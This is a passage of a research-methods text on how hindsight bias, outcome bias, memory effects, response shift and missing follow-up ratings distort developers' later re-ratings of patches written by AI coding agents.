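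The division may help explain why some studies find less hindsight bias after failures than after successes, while others find more. In one explanation that Roese and Vohs discuss, people who feel in control of a situation protect themselves by claiming that nobody could have foreseen the failure. Bystanders have no such motive and would rather think that they knew it all along.

If that is right, the developer who accepted patch A may say the problem was impossible to spot, while the colleague who repaired it says it was obvious. The colleague's hindsight bias would then be a poor guide to the developer's, which might even be in the opposite direction.

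### How strong the effect is

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42).

These results are closer than they look, because a difference of 0.39 standard deviations between two groups of the same size corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19. If the estimates in both groups follow a bell curve, there is about a 61% chance that a random person who knows the outcome will think it more likely than a random person who doesn't, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

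The effect on judgements about patches may be smaller. Both reviews found a larger bias for "almanac" questions, which ask for facts such as the distance between two cities. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories. Of the 95 studies they reviewed, 83 were published. If researchers tend not to publish studies that find no effect, the true average is lower than 0.39.

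For reversals, the share of people who would change their decision matters more. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that this share could be as low as 0%, with an upper limit between 7% and 27% depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome. Even 27% is less than the 32% flip rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, so plain inconsistency could easily be mistaken for hindsight bias.

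Attempts to repeat the classic experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. One, with 890 people, succeeded and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two, from 2024 and 2025, failed, and the later one concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that a replication with 608 people confirmed another early study of hindsight bias, finding a difference of 0.40.

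Failed replications are to be expected if the samples are small, because an experiment needs about 100 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.39. However, both successful replications came from the same 2021 paper, so they aren't fully independent. Overall, the evidence still favours a real but modest effect.

### Taking the outcome away again

An online experiment with 90 people casts doubt on theories of hindsight bias in which learning an outcome permanently changes how people remember a situation. Such a change would make an unbiased judgement impossible afterwards. Each person read two short scenarios, such as one in which scientists treat a hurricane with a chemical and it then grows either stronger or weaker. For one scenario, they estimated the probabilities before seeing the outcome and again after seeing it. For the other, they made their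 first estimate after seeing the outcome and their second with the outcome no longer on the page.

The table gives the average probability for the outcome that had supposedly happened.

| Order | First estimate | Second estimate | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome hidden, then shown | 49.8% | 62.8% | 63.2% |
| Outcome shown, then hidden | 58.9% | 49.2% | 54.2% |

People gave higher estimates whenever the outcome was on the page, despite instructions to ignore it. When the outcome was removed, their average estimate fell to almost exactly that of people who had never seen it. The 64 people who returned two weeks later gave estimates closer to their own last answer than to what they knew about the outcome.

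One interpretation is that people take a prominently displayed outcome as a hint to use it. If so, a form that prints "patch A needed a 16-hour repair" directly above "What did you expect in January?" will produce some of the bias it is supposed to measure. The researcher should put the question about January on its own page, with no mention of the repair.

However, people who see a question again right after answering it may guess that the experimenter wants a different answer. We also can't tell from the averages whether each person returned to the estimate they would have given at the start. The participants had only read one sentence about a hurricane, so removing a sentence from a form will do less to reduce bias in a developer who spent two working days on the repair.

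### Good decisions with bad results

To test for outcome bias, researchers have to make sure people aren't inferring the odds from the result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, did this by stating the odds. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a 55-year-old man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

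The students rated seven such pairs of cases, which differed only in the result. They scored the successful case higher 44% of the time and the failed case higher 9% of the time. The rest of the time, they gave both the same score, partly because some remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

Baron and Hershey also tested a choice much like the one between the two patches. A man can take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, worth $240 on average. Forty students rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30.

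| His choice | What happened | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| The certain $200 | The gamble would have paid nothing | 15.1 |
| The certain $200 | The gamble would have paid $300 | 9.3 |

Even though the students knew the exact odds, losing changed their average rating from approval to disapproval. The last two rows show that the result of the option he rejected also affected the ratings. Telling the developer what happened to patch B may therefore bias her view of whether she chose well, although she needs that information to say which patch was worth more.

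Another experiment tested trust by asking students whether they would let a classmate choose a deck of cards for them. A red card paid $20 and a black card paid nothing. The ordinary deck was half red, and the "mystery deck" had an unknown mix. Some students read about a classmate who chose the mystery deck, won, and then switched to the ordinary deck, while others read about one who lost before switching.

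The loser made the better decision, because a black card from the mystery deck suggests that the deck contains more black cards, while a red card is a reason to stay with it. But 13 students became more willing to trust the winner and only 1 became less willing, while 3 became more willing to trust the loser and 12 became less willing. A developer could make the same error by giving more work to a careless coding agent whose first few patches happened to work.

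### The 2023 replication

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online. Each person read only one version, so nobody had an earlier answer to repeat. The scale again ran from −3 to 3.

| Who decided to operate | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
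| The physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These differences are two to three times the average effect for hindsight bias, but they come from a single scenario in which a man lives or dies. People would probably react less strongly to a patch being repaired.

Failure lowered the ratings, but both averages stayed above zero, so on average people still thought the decision was correct. In the terms used for the patches, the average rating dropped but did not reverse. However, opinions varied much more after failure than after success, so some people probably judged the decision to be wrong.

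Neither this replication nor the original experiment included people who rated the decision without knowing the result, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from success raising the rating and how much from failure lowering it. Good luck may make mediocre work look excellent, which is another reason to follow up on the patches that didn't fail.

Participants in the two studies also differed on whether outcomes should count. Baron and Hershey asked eight students in their first experiment, and seven said that outcomes should not affect the rating. In the replication, only 44 people, about 6%, said so. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after success, by 0.64 standard deviations, though with so few people the true difference could be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

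So most people in the larger study thought it was right to consider the result, and were following their own rule when they did. A researcher who asks developers whether patch A was good work "given what could be known then" can't assume they will ignore the repair, and should ask them separately whether they think it ought to count.

In both studies, people judged somebody else's decision. Baron and Hershey didn't test whether people judge their own decisions the same way, but they cite earlier experiments suggesting that people do. The developer is judging both the agent's code and her own decision to accept it.

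### When a bad result is fair evidence

It can be reasonable for people to let results affect their ratings, because they often can't see how a decision was made. Baron and Hershey accept that if the decision-maker had information the rater lacks, a bad result is some evidence that the decision was bad. They tried to rule this out by telling participants that they had all the relevant information, but concede that some participants may not have believed it.

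Suppose a coding agent tests 80% of its patches properly, and 10% of those break. It does a careless job on the other 20%, and half of those break. The developer can't tell which kind patch A is, so in January she should think there is a 20% chance that it was careless work. After it breaks, the chance is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 56\%.$$

She is right to think less of the work than before. If patch A had held, the chance that the work was careless would have fallen to about 12%, and she could reasonably have raised her score.

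Now suppose she reads a full record of the agent's tests and sees that patch A was properly tested. She then learns nothing more from the break about how well the agent worked, so lowering her score would be outcome bias. Raters should give the result less weight when they can inspect more of the work.

This defence is stronger for AI-written code than for the heart operation. An agent can deliver thousands of lines, more than most people will read closely, and its description may leave out what it failed to check. Much of the drop in a patch's rating after a bug may therefore be justified. But people can still overreact. If developers who know the figures above put the chance of careless work at 90% after the code breaks, they are well above the 56% that the evidence supports.

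### Writing down reasons at delivery

Recording the developer's forecast at delivery is the simplest protection against hindsight bias, because the researcher doesn't have to rely on the developer's memory of it. Roese and Vohs also cite evidence that people who think more carefully about a question the first time recall their answer better and show less hindsight bias.

It would also help to record her reasons in a note such as "All tests pass. Depends on an outside date library that could change. I need this by Friday." Rereading it in April would remind her what she knew and why patch A seemed worth the risk. Aiyer and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Sezer and others in which evaluators showed less outcome bias when their attention was first drawn to the decision-makers' intentions. The note should leave out her original score because she might simply repeat it.

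Like making a forecast, writing reasons down could change the first rating, so developers should write the same kind of note for control patches.

### Considering the opposite outcome

Another remedy is to have people explain how things could have turned out differently. The developer might describe two ways patch A could have lasted the year without a repair. For a patch that held, she would explain how it could have broken.

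Roese and Vohs describe this method as consistently effective. In one study they cite, physicians learned the correct diagnosis of a case and then judged how likely it had seemed. Those who first gave a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias, but still some. Roese and Vohs recommend asking for no more than two or three alternatives. People asked for ten struggle to think of them, and may take that difficulty as a sign that no other outcome was realistic.

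In the studies Guilbault and colleagues reviewed, however, attempts to reduce hindsight bias did not, on average, make it smaller. That average combines different methods, so considering the opposite may work even if others fail, but it would be unwise to assume that it has removed the bias.

The remedy can also overcorrect. Explaining how patch A might have held will tend to lower the developer's estimate of the repair chance, whether or not that estimate was too high. If she correctly recalled her forecast of 10% before the exercise but recalls 5% after it, the exercise has introduced an error. The researcher can detect this only if the original forecast was recorded.

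### Fresh raters who do and don't know the result

People who don't know the result can't be biased by it, so a researcher can ask developers who have never heard of patch A whether it was good work given what could be known in January. Git can restore the project as it stood on the day of delivery, so these raters can see the same files and run the same tests as the original developer.

A random half of the raters should also learn that patch A later needed a 16-hour repair. If the uninformed raters give it an average of 7 and the informed raters 5.5, knowing about the repair lowered the average rating by 1.5 points. Part of this gap could be fair, because raters who know the patch broke may search harder and find a real mistake in the code.

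To isolate outcome bias, the researcher should choose patches that broke for a reason nobody could have found in the files, such as a later change to an outside library, and tell both halves of the raters how likely such a change was. Raters who hear about the repair then learn nothing more about the quality of the work, so any remaining gap between the two halves' ratings is bias.

The result gives a rough idea of how much bias might affect the original developer's own rating. Suppose she also answers the question about good work, and her score for patch A falls from 8 to 5 while the controls fall by 1 point. A bias of 1.5 points would account for most of the remaining 2-point drop. This assumes that she reacts to the repair as strangers do, but they didn't choose patch A or lose two days repairing it.

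If outcome bias is as strong as in the case of the patient who chose his own operation, about 27 raters in each half would give the study an 80% chance of detecting it. If the bias is half as strong, the study needs a little over 100 in each half. It should also cover many patches, because adding raters for patch A can't show whether the result applies to other patches.

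## What raters remember of the first rating

In April, the developer may remember that she gave patch A an 8 and repeat that score even though the repair has changed her mind, which would hide a reversal. If she has forgotten that she needed the fix by a Friday deadline, she may instead create a reversal by marking patch A down because she can't see why she accepted such fragile code.

### Repeating the first answer

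People repeat earlier answers partly to look consistent and partly to avoid thinking the question through again. Many of Baron and Hershey's students said they had done this when they judged the same medical decision with a good result and with a bad one. The researchers placed the matching cases as far apart as they could in a list of 15, but the students still remembered their earlier answers.

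This was one reason Aiyer and colleagues showed each person only one version in their replication. The gap between ratings after success and after failure rose from 0.90 points in the original experiment to 1.36 in the replication when the physician decided, and from 0.25 to 0.86 when the patient did. Memory may explain part of the difference, but it is unclear how much, because the original had only 20 students and the replication recruited adults online.

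Copying can also make a repair look more influential than it was. Suppose no developer's preference has changed, and people who judge a pair of patches afresh flip 32% of the time, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. If half of the developers copy their old answers for the control pairs, only 16% of those pairs flip. If news of a repair makes those same developers reconsider patch A, 32% of the pairs with a repair flip. Copying has hidden half of the ordinary inconsistency in the controls, and the resulting 16-point gap could be mistaken for an effect of the repair. Researchers can reduce this problem by having developers reread the code and write a new reason for every rating, including those of the controls.

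### How long people remember a score

Rettig, Blom and Höhne (2023), in *Memory Effects*, asked members of a German online panel two questions about the environment, each on a scale from 0 to 10. About 20 minutes later, they asked people whether they remembered each answer, and had them repeat it or give their best guess. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, used the same questions and tested recall the same way after four months.

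| | After 20 minutes | After four months |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to remember the answer | 84% | 31% |
| Exactly right, if they claimed to remember | 64% | 34% |
| Exactly right, if they didn't | 44% | 27% |
| Exactly right overall | 61% | 29% |

An older Dutch study by van Meurs and Saris, which Rettig and Struminskaya cite, falls in between, with about 40% exactly right after two weeks.

People who said they had forgotten were often right anyway, because their opinion was the same or they guessed well. Suppose their success rate is what anyone would manage without memory. The share $m$ of claimants who really remembered after 20 minutes is then given by

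$$m + (1 - m) \times 0.44 = 0.64,$$

so $m$ is about 0.36. Since 84% claimed to remember, people truly remembered about 30% of all answers. The same calculation gives about 3% after four months. Both figures may be slightly high, because people with extreme opinions were more likely to claim that they remembered, and they may also be less likely to change their minds.

In the simulated shop, only minutes separated the two ratings, so many shoppers could have repeated their first score. Repetition would have made the fall in the immediate-feedback model's ratings smaller, which makes that fall more convincing. But it could also partly explain why the hindsight model's average rating stayed steady, so that result is weaker evidence.

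Copying should be much rarer after three months, and it may already matter little after three weeks. Rettig and Struminskaya cite an experiment by McKelvie in which people repeated a set of measurements after 17 to 25 days. They were almost equally consistent whether they were encouraged to reuse their old answers or discouraged from doing so.

Repeating the rating only a few days after delivery, as a study might do to pick out firm preferences, is riskier. If 30% of developers repeat their first answer from memory and the rest have a 20% error rate on each rating, 78% of the second answers will match the first instead of 68%, and the preferences will look firmer than they are. Waiting three weeks would help, but by then some of the patches will have needed a fix.

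Patches may also be easier to remember than survey questions, because the developer might spend an hour reading patch A and then work with it for months. After 20 minutes, people in the German panel correctly repeated 85% of answers at either end of the scale and 56% of the others, so she would probably remember a 10 better than a 7. Answers on a short scale are also easier to repeat. In another study that Rettig and colleagues cite, 88% of people correctly repeated their answer on a five-point scale.

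A researcher can hide the developer's old score, but the developer can still see which patch she chose because patch A is in the project and patch B isn't. Choices between patches that nobody has used yet are easier to forget.

Raters might also remember less if they have more patches to rate. Van Meurs and Saris found that people remembered less when they had answered similar questions in between, but later studies found that extra tasks made no difference. Rating 30 similar patches from 0 to 10 is probably safer than giving two patches star ratings, though raters may still remember, like the students who remembered their answers among 15 medical cases.

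### Forgetting what the patch was for

If the developer has forgotten her score, she has to judge patch A again, so she needs to know what she rated the first time. By April, colleagues may have edited the same file a dozen times. If she opens the current version, she will be rating their work and the repair along with patch A. She may also have forgotten that patch B was the only alternative, and compare patch A with what a newer agent could write today.

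People also tend to fill gaps in their memory with their present opinions. Rettig and Struminskaya describe a study by Jaspers and others that asked people to recall attitudes they had reported more than ten years earlier. Those who now had a more favourable attitude towards homosexuality tended to report, wrongly, that they had been more favourable in the past too. A developer who has turned against patch A might similarly insist that she never liked it, and a researcher without her January rating would miss the reversal. Unlike hindsight bias, this error can occur without a known outcome.

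BITE, a browser extension by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, showed people their original prompt and the chatbot's answer on the follow-up screen to remind them of the context. In interviews, reassessing an answer seemed to depend on whether people could reconstruct what they had asked, which parts of the answer they had used and what had happened next. Participants who shared their browsing history said it helped them remember what they had read and which alternatives they had considered. One participant found it hard to reflect on an answer when she had gone back and forth with the chatbot. Developers often work with coding agents this way, so a follow-up screen that showed only the last request could leave out constraints from earlier messages.

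People changed the relevance score for 54 of the 71 conversations, so seeing the old conversation didn't lead them to copy their earlier scores on every quality. But BITE's screen showed both the old prompt and answer, which remind the person of what they knew at the time, and a summary of what the user had done since. Everyone in the study saw both, so the results can't show how much either one affected the ratings.

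For a patch, the researcher can show the original material separately from the consequences. The developer first sees a snapshot of the project from the day of delivery, along with the bug report, the agent's messages, patch B and her own note about the deadline. She sees the record of the repair only after that. She should get the same kind of snapshot for the control patches, because rereading any patch may reveal faults that she missed in January.

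### When a 4 no longer means the same thing

A developer who remembers everything may still use the scale differently in April. Researchers who study patients' quality of life call this "response shift". Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, describe three forms of it:

- *Recalibration* is a change in a person's internal standard. The developer might give a 4 to code that she would once have given a 6, because newer agents write cleaner code.
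- *Reprioritization* is a change in values. She might care more about upkeep than she did in January, and less about speed.
- *Reconceptualization* is a change in what the question means to her. She might now think that a good patch has to include documentation.

If recalibration lowers the scores of patches A and B equally, it can't reverse their order, though it can push either below the developer's cut-off of 5. Reprioritization can reverse the order, and the reversal would be a real change of preference even if patch A never broke.

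Spending 16 hours on the repair may also make her stricter about all code. Patch C's score would then fall too, and subtracting that fall would remove part of the repair's effect. A researcher can look for this by checking whether scores for control patches fall further among developers whose own patches broke than among other developers.

### Rating the past on today's standard

The usual test for recalibration is the "then-test". At follow-up, people rate their present state and then immediately rate their earlier state again, using their present standard. They are supposed to make a new judgement instead of recalling their old score. Marmura, Getgood and Bryant (2026), in *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, define the result as

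$$\text{recalibration} = (\text{later} - \text{then-test}) - (\text{later} - \text{original}) = \text{original} - \text{then-test}.$$

Suppose the developer gives patch A an 8 in January and a 5 in April, and says in April that by her current standard it deserved a 6 in January. Under the formula, two of the three lost points come from her stricter standard and one comes from the repair.

Marmura and colleagues used the then-test with patients one and two years after knee ligament surgery. The average shift was between 3 and 18 points out of 100, depending on the questionnaire. Looking back, patients generally rated their pre-surgery knees as worse than they had at the time. About three quarters of patients shifted by at least 10 points on at least one measure.

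That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were six scores. If random error gave each score a 20% chance of moving by 10 points, and the errors were independent, about 74% of patients ($1 - 0.8^6$) would have at least one such shift. Random errors largely cancel in the averages, but people may also misremember in a consistent direction. Someone pleased with the operation might recall the old knee as worse than it was.

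Taminiau-Bloem and colleagues tested how well people recall their earlier state. They had 24 cancer patients think aloud while answering the same seven questions before and after radiotherapy, about six weeks apart. In the second interview, the researchers jogged the patients' memories and then gave them a then-test, which asked them to rate their earlier state again. Patients referred to the same period as in the first interview and described it similarly in only 60 of 162 then-test answers. One man, asked about his social life in the week before radiotherapy, described the time before his diagnosis, when he "wasn't sick". In another answer, the patient reused the score just given for present health.

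The then-test also depends on people using the same standard for two ratings made minutes apart. But the researchers found 83 cases in which patients changed what they compared themselves with between the then-test and the rating just before it, and 70 between the two interviews. The study was small and relied on the researchers' coding of what patients said, but it casts doubt on a popular method. More than half of the studies in *The Role of Response-Shift in Studies Assessing Quality of Life Outcomes*, a review of research on cancer patients, used the then-test.

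A developer can reopen patch A exactly as it was, whereas a patient can't revisit the week before treatment. But the developer still knows about the repair, so hindsight or outcome bias could lower her then-test score. Re-rating patch C, the control, also avoids that problem, because she has heard nothing about it. An unchanged control patch therefore works like a then-test that doesn't depend on remembering the code.

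### Fixed reference outputs

One control patch shows how far the developer's standard has moved at one point on the scale, but her standard may have moved further at other points. A set of reference patches, from poor to excellent, can measure this if she scores them in both sessions. They should come from projects she doesn't work on, so that she learns nothing new about them between sessions.

Suppose she gives three reference patches a 3, a 6 and a 9 in January, and a 2, a 4 and a 6 in April. Her April scores are two thirds of her January scores, so a patch she likes as much as before would go from 8 to about 5.3. If patch A goes from 8 to 5, the repair accounts for only about 0.3 of the 3-point drop. A researcher who had only the middle patch, which fell by 2 points, would have attributed 1 point to the repair.

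Three scores from one person are too noisy for this calculation, so a real study would need more reference patches or an average across many developers. Another option is to print a few scored examples next to the scale, such as a patch that counts as a 4. This may keep the developer's standard steady, but the study can't also use those examples to measure how much her standard drifts, because she has been told their scores.

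### Three ways to ask again

The researcher also has to decide whether the developer should see her first rating.

| Format | What the developer does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| First rating hidden | Scores patch A afresh | Random changes look like changes of mind |
| First rating shown | Sees her 8 and gives a new score | She stays too close to the 8 |
| "Would you change your rating?" | Gives a new score only if she says yes | Saying no is easier |

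Survey researchers sometimes show people their earlier answers and ask whether anything has changed, a method called dependent interviewing. It reduces false reports of change, but Rettig and colleagues cite two studies in which people failed to report real changes, apparently because agreeing with the old answer was easier.

The third format can also push people the other way. If the researcher has just told the developer about a 16-hour repair, asking whether she would change her rating suggests to her that she should. Gebreegziabher and colleagues describe BITE's follow-up similarly, as asking whether the user would rate the conversation differently after acting on it.

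For most studies, it is best to hide the first rating until the developer has given the second, because she can't ignore the old score once she has seen it. The researcher can then show her both ratings and ask whether she changed her mind or can't explain the difference.

Researchers can measure how much the format matters by assigning it at random, with repaired and control pairs in every group. Suppose preferences flip in 50% of repaired pairs and 32% of control pairs when the first choice is hidden, and in 20% and 4% when it is shown. The excess is similar, at 18 and 16 points, but it implies different shares of real reversals. With the hidden format's 20% error rate, an excess of 18 points implies that half of the preferences really reversed. Far fewer random flips mask real reversals in the shown format, so 16 points implies that only about a sixth did. This gap would suggest that seeing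 the old choice kept many developers from reporting a change.

A more direct check is to include a few patches that turn out to have a disqualifying fault, such as deleting customers' data. Nearly every developer who accepted one should reject it at the second rating. If developers who can see their first verdict stand by it much more often than those who can't, showing the verdict is hiding reversals.

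## Missing second ratings

Some second ratings never arrive, however the researcher words the follow-up. The developer may have left the company or ignored the message. She may have rejected the patch in January, so nobody used it and it had no consequences to rate. Or the researcher may contact developers only when a patch breaks, and so get no second ratings for patches that worked.

### Raters who don't come back

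Suppose 30 of 100 developers have changed their minds about the AI's work and are now annoyed with it. If annoyance makes them less likely to answer the follow-up, perhaps 40% of them reply, compared with 60% of the other 70. The researcher then finds 12 reversals among 54 replies, or 22%. But if annoyed developers want to complain and contented ones see no need to write, the reply rates might be swapped, giving 18 reversals among 46 replies, or 39%. About half the developers drop out in either case, so the researcher can't tell from the dropout rate which one happened.

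Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 158 eligible professional software engineers in October 2024 for *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, and 95 of them completed a second questionnaire six months later. The 40% who dropped out didn't differ significantly from the rest in gender, experience, role, programming language, company size or country. Vella and Blincoe still warn that engineers who had become disillusioned with AI may not have wanted to fill in another questionnaire about it, which would make opinions look more stable than they were.

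The published averages also allow a rough check on two opinions about AI, which those six characteristics don't cover. Engineers rated from 1 to 5 whether AI made them spend less or more time on various tasks. For writing code, the average in the first survey was 2.10, both for everyone and for the people matched across the two surveys. For reviewing code, it was 3.03 for everyone and 2.93 for the matched group, so the unmatched people must have averaged about 3.2. Perhaps people who found that AI gave them more code to review were more likely to leave, though a gap of this size could be due to chance.

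Among the 95 who stayed, 77% gave AI's effect on their productivity the same rating both times. For all 158, the figure could be as low as 46% if everyone who left had changed their answer, or as high as 86% if none had.

People can also be missing from a study from the start. In August 2025, METR began a new trial of how much AI speeds up open-source developers. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly chose which ones they had to do without AI. METR (2026) reports that more developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, and another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which it thinks made the problem worse.

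In METR's trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten returning developers and 4% less for 47 new ones, but neither result was statistically significant. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because the people and tasks that would benefit most from AI were missing. A study of preference reversals could easily lose both some of AI's keenest users, as METR's trial did, and people who have stopped liking AI, as Vella and Blincoe worry theirs did.

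### Patches nobody used

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes a similar gap in bail decisions, where a court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out the same difficulty in hiring, since employers see how well applicants do the job only if they hire them. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) traces the problem to judging a decision process with data from that same process.

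If developers follow up only the patches they accepted, they can report only reversals from approval to regret. Suppose they accept 70 of 100 patches and later regret 14, a reversal rate of 20%. The rate for all 100 patches would be 17% if they would also have changed their minds about 3 of the 30 they rejected, and 29% if they would have changed their minds about 15. Following up only accepted patches may also make developers look too optimistic about AI code, even if they reject good patches as often as they accept bad ones. High first scores also tend to fall when work is rated again, which adds to this impression.

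The developer choosing between patches A and B also sees how only one of them turns out. If the patch she chose breaks, she is comparing it with one that nobody ran and that might have broken too, so some of her reversals would disappear if she could see how both patches did. If the chosen patch holds, she may miss a good reason to reverse, like the simulated customer who never heard about the cheaper dishwasher. The observed reversal rate could therefore be too high or too low.

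Comparing reviewers who differ in strictness can supply some of the missing information. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a case with no known outcome under one decision-maker might have had one under another. Suppose a project assigns 100 patches at random to a strict reviewer and another 100 to a lenient one. The strict reviewer accepts 60, of which 6 break, and the lenient reviewer accepts 90, of which 18 break. If the lenient reviewer accepts everything the strict one would, the extra 30 patches account for 12 of the failures, so about 40% of the patches that only the lenient reviewer would accept break. The outcomes of the 10 patches that both would reject remain unknown.

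This shows what happened to the patches but not whether the strict reviewer would change her verdict. To find that out, the researcher would have to collect her ratings of the lenient reviewer's patches at delivery and later tell her how they turned out.

### Asking only after a failure

Researchers who trace later changes to the code can easily contact developers when a bug fix appears, and may be tempted to contact only those developers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accepted patches break, and the developers now wish they had rejected 30 of them. Developers also regret accepting 19 of the 950 patches that don't break, perhaps because nobody used the new feature or because the code was awkward to extend.

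A follow-up triggered by failures would give a reversal rate of 60%, far above the 4.9% rate for all 1,000 patches, and would miss 19 of the 49 reversals.

The BITE browser extension waited for a matching email rather than a failure, so the direction of the bias is harder to guess. Someone who gives up on a chatbot's travel plan may never get a booking confirmation, so BITE would miss that disappointment. It would also miss a recipe that turned out well, unless the cook got an email about it.

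### How much the missing ratings could change

Trust fell in 32 of the 71 conversations that BITE's users rated twice, or 45%. The other 111 of the 182 conversations have no pair of ratings. If trust fell in none of those, the share for all 182 is

$$\frac{32}{182} \approx 17.6\%,$$

and if it fell in all of them, the share is

$$\frac{32 + 111}{182} \approx 78.6\%.$$

The two differ by 61 percentage points, which is the share of conversations without a pair of ratings. Trust fell in most of the 182 conversations only if it fell in at least 60 of the 111 without a pair, and the data can't show whether it did.

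The figure of 71 fits the study's averages. Harmfulness ratings rose in 15 conversations, and the average change was 0.21 points, which is what 15 one-point rises across 71 conversations would give. It is less certain that 182 is the right total. BITE let people ignore the first prompt, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't report how many of the 182 conversations received a first rating. Conversations without one can't show a drop in rating. If only 120 conversations had a first rating, the range would be 27% to 68%.

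They also don't separate the conversations where BITE never sent a follow-up from those where the user ignored one. BITE's matching rule caused the first kind of loss, but the second may depend on how the user felt about the answer. A follow-up system should record every prompt it sends, including those that get no reply.

A researcher can narrow the range by ruling out extreme values for the missing conversations. If trust fell in 20% to 60% of them, it fell in 30% to 54% of all 182 conversations. However, the 20% and 60% limits are guesses unless other data support them.

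### Giving some replies more weight

If researchers know which kinds of raters tend not to give a second rating, they can count the remaining raters of those kinds more heavily. This is called inverse probability weighting, because each reply's weight is 1 divided by its probability of being in the data.

In this example, a researcher follows up 200 patches, and developers reply less often about the large ones.

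| | Small patches | Large patches |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-ups sent | 100 | 100 |
| Replies | 80 | 40 |
| Reversals among the replies | 8 | 16 |
| Weight of each reply | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 1/0.4 = 2.5 |
| Reversals after weighting | 10 | 40 |

The unweighted reversal rate is 24 out of 120, or 20%. Weighting raises it to 50 out of 200, or 25%, because each reply about a large patch then also represents developers who didn't answer.

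De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that weighting requires whether an outcome is missing to be unrelated to what it would have been, once the researcher has allowed for recorded characteristics such as patch size. That is doubtful here, because a developer who has just spent two days repairing a large patch may be both angry with it and too busy to reply. If 70% of the 60 developers who didn't reply about large patches had reversed their preference, the true reversal rate would be 34%, and weighting would have corrected only a third of the error.

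Every case must also have some chance of appearing in the data. A patch that every developer would reject has no chance of being used, so its weight would be 1 divided by 0. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this condition rarely holds under selective labels, since nobody sees the outcomes of the cases that are easiest to reject. Very small chances also cause problems, because at a 2% chance a single reply counts as 50, and one careless answer can change the result.

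De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest getting around this problem when training predictive models by treating rejection as the correct answer in cases that experts almost always reject. They tried this on data from a child-abuse hotline, where outcomes were known only for calls that staff had passed on for investigation. But the method would be circular in a study of reversals, because it would fill in the missing second verdict with the first and so assume that nobody would have changed their mind about a rejected patch.

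*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on similar conditions to reach a single estimate. When decision-makers know things that the data don't record, it can give only a range for some measures. The developer often has such knowledge. For example, she may have rejected a patch after watching it crash on her own laptop.

### Trimming the group that replied more

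Experiments with random assignment allow another approach. Suppose 200 developers have patches that broke without their knowledge. The researcher tells a random half about the repair just before the second rating and the other half just after it. Of the 100 informed developers, 80 reply and 40 of them reverse their preference (50%). Of the 100 uninformed developers, 60 reply and 19 of them reverse (32%). The news seems to have prompted some people to reply who otherwise wouldn't, so the 18-point gap may partly reflect differences in who replied.

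Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a method for this kind of problem while studying Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. The programme had a randomised trial, but a person's wage is visible only if they have a job, and training can affect who gets one. Applied to the developers, the method works as follows:

1. Find the excess replies. The informed group has 80 and the uninformed group 60, so the excess is 20, or $(0.80 - 0.60)/0.80 = 25\%$ of the informed replies.
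2. Remove 20 reversals from the informed group. That leaves 20 reversals among 60 replies, or 33%, which is the lowest possible rate for the people who would have replied anyway.
3. Put those back and remove 20 replies without a reversal. That leaves 40 reversals among 60 replies, or 67%, the highest possible rate.
4. Subtract the uninformed group's 32% from each. The news raised the reversal rate by between 2 and 35 percentage points.

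This range covers only developers who would reply whether or not they had heard about the repair. It leaves out, for example, someone who replied only because the news made her angry. It also doesn't account for sampling error, which would make the range wider.

The method assumes that whether a developer is in the informed group is unrelated to how she would rate the patch or whether she would reply. Random assignment ensures this, though Lee points out that the method isn't limited to experiments. It can't be applied to BITE's data, which had no comparison group, or to a comparison of accepted and rejected patches, because developers rejected the ones they expected to be worse. The method also assumes that the news affects replies in only one direction, which Lee calls "monotonicity". This assumption fails if hearing about a repair makes some developers keen to complain and others too embarrassed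 to answer.

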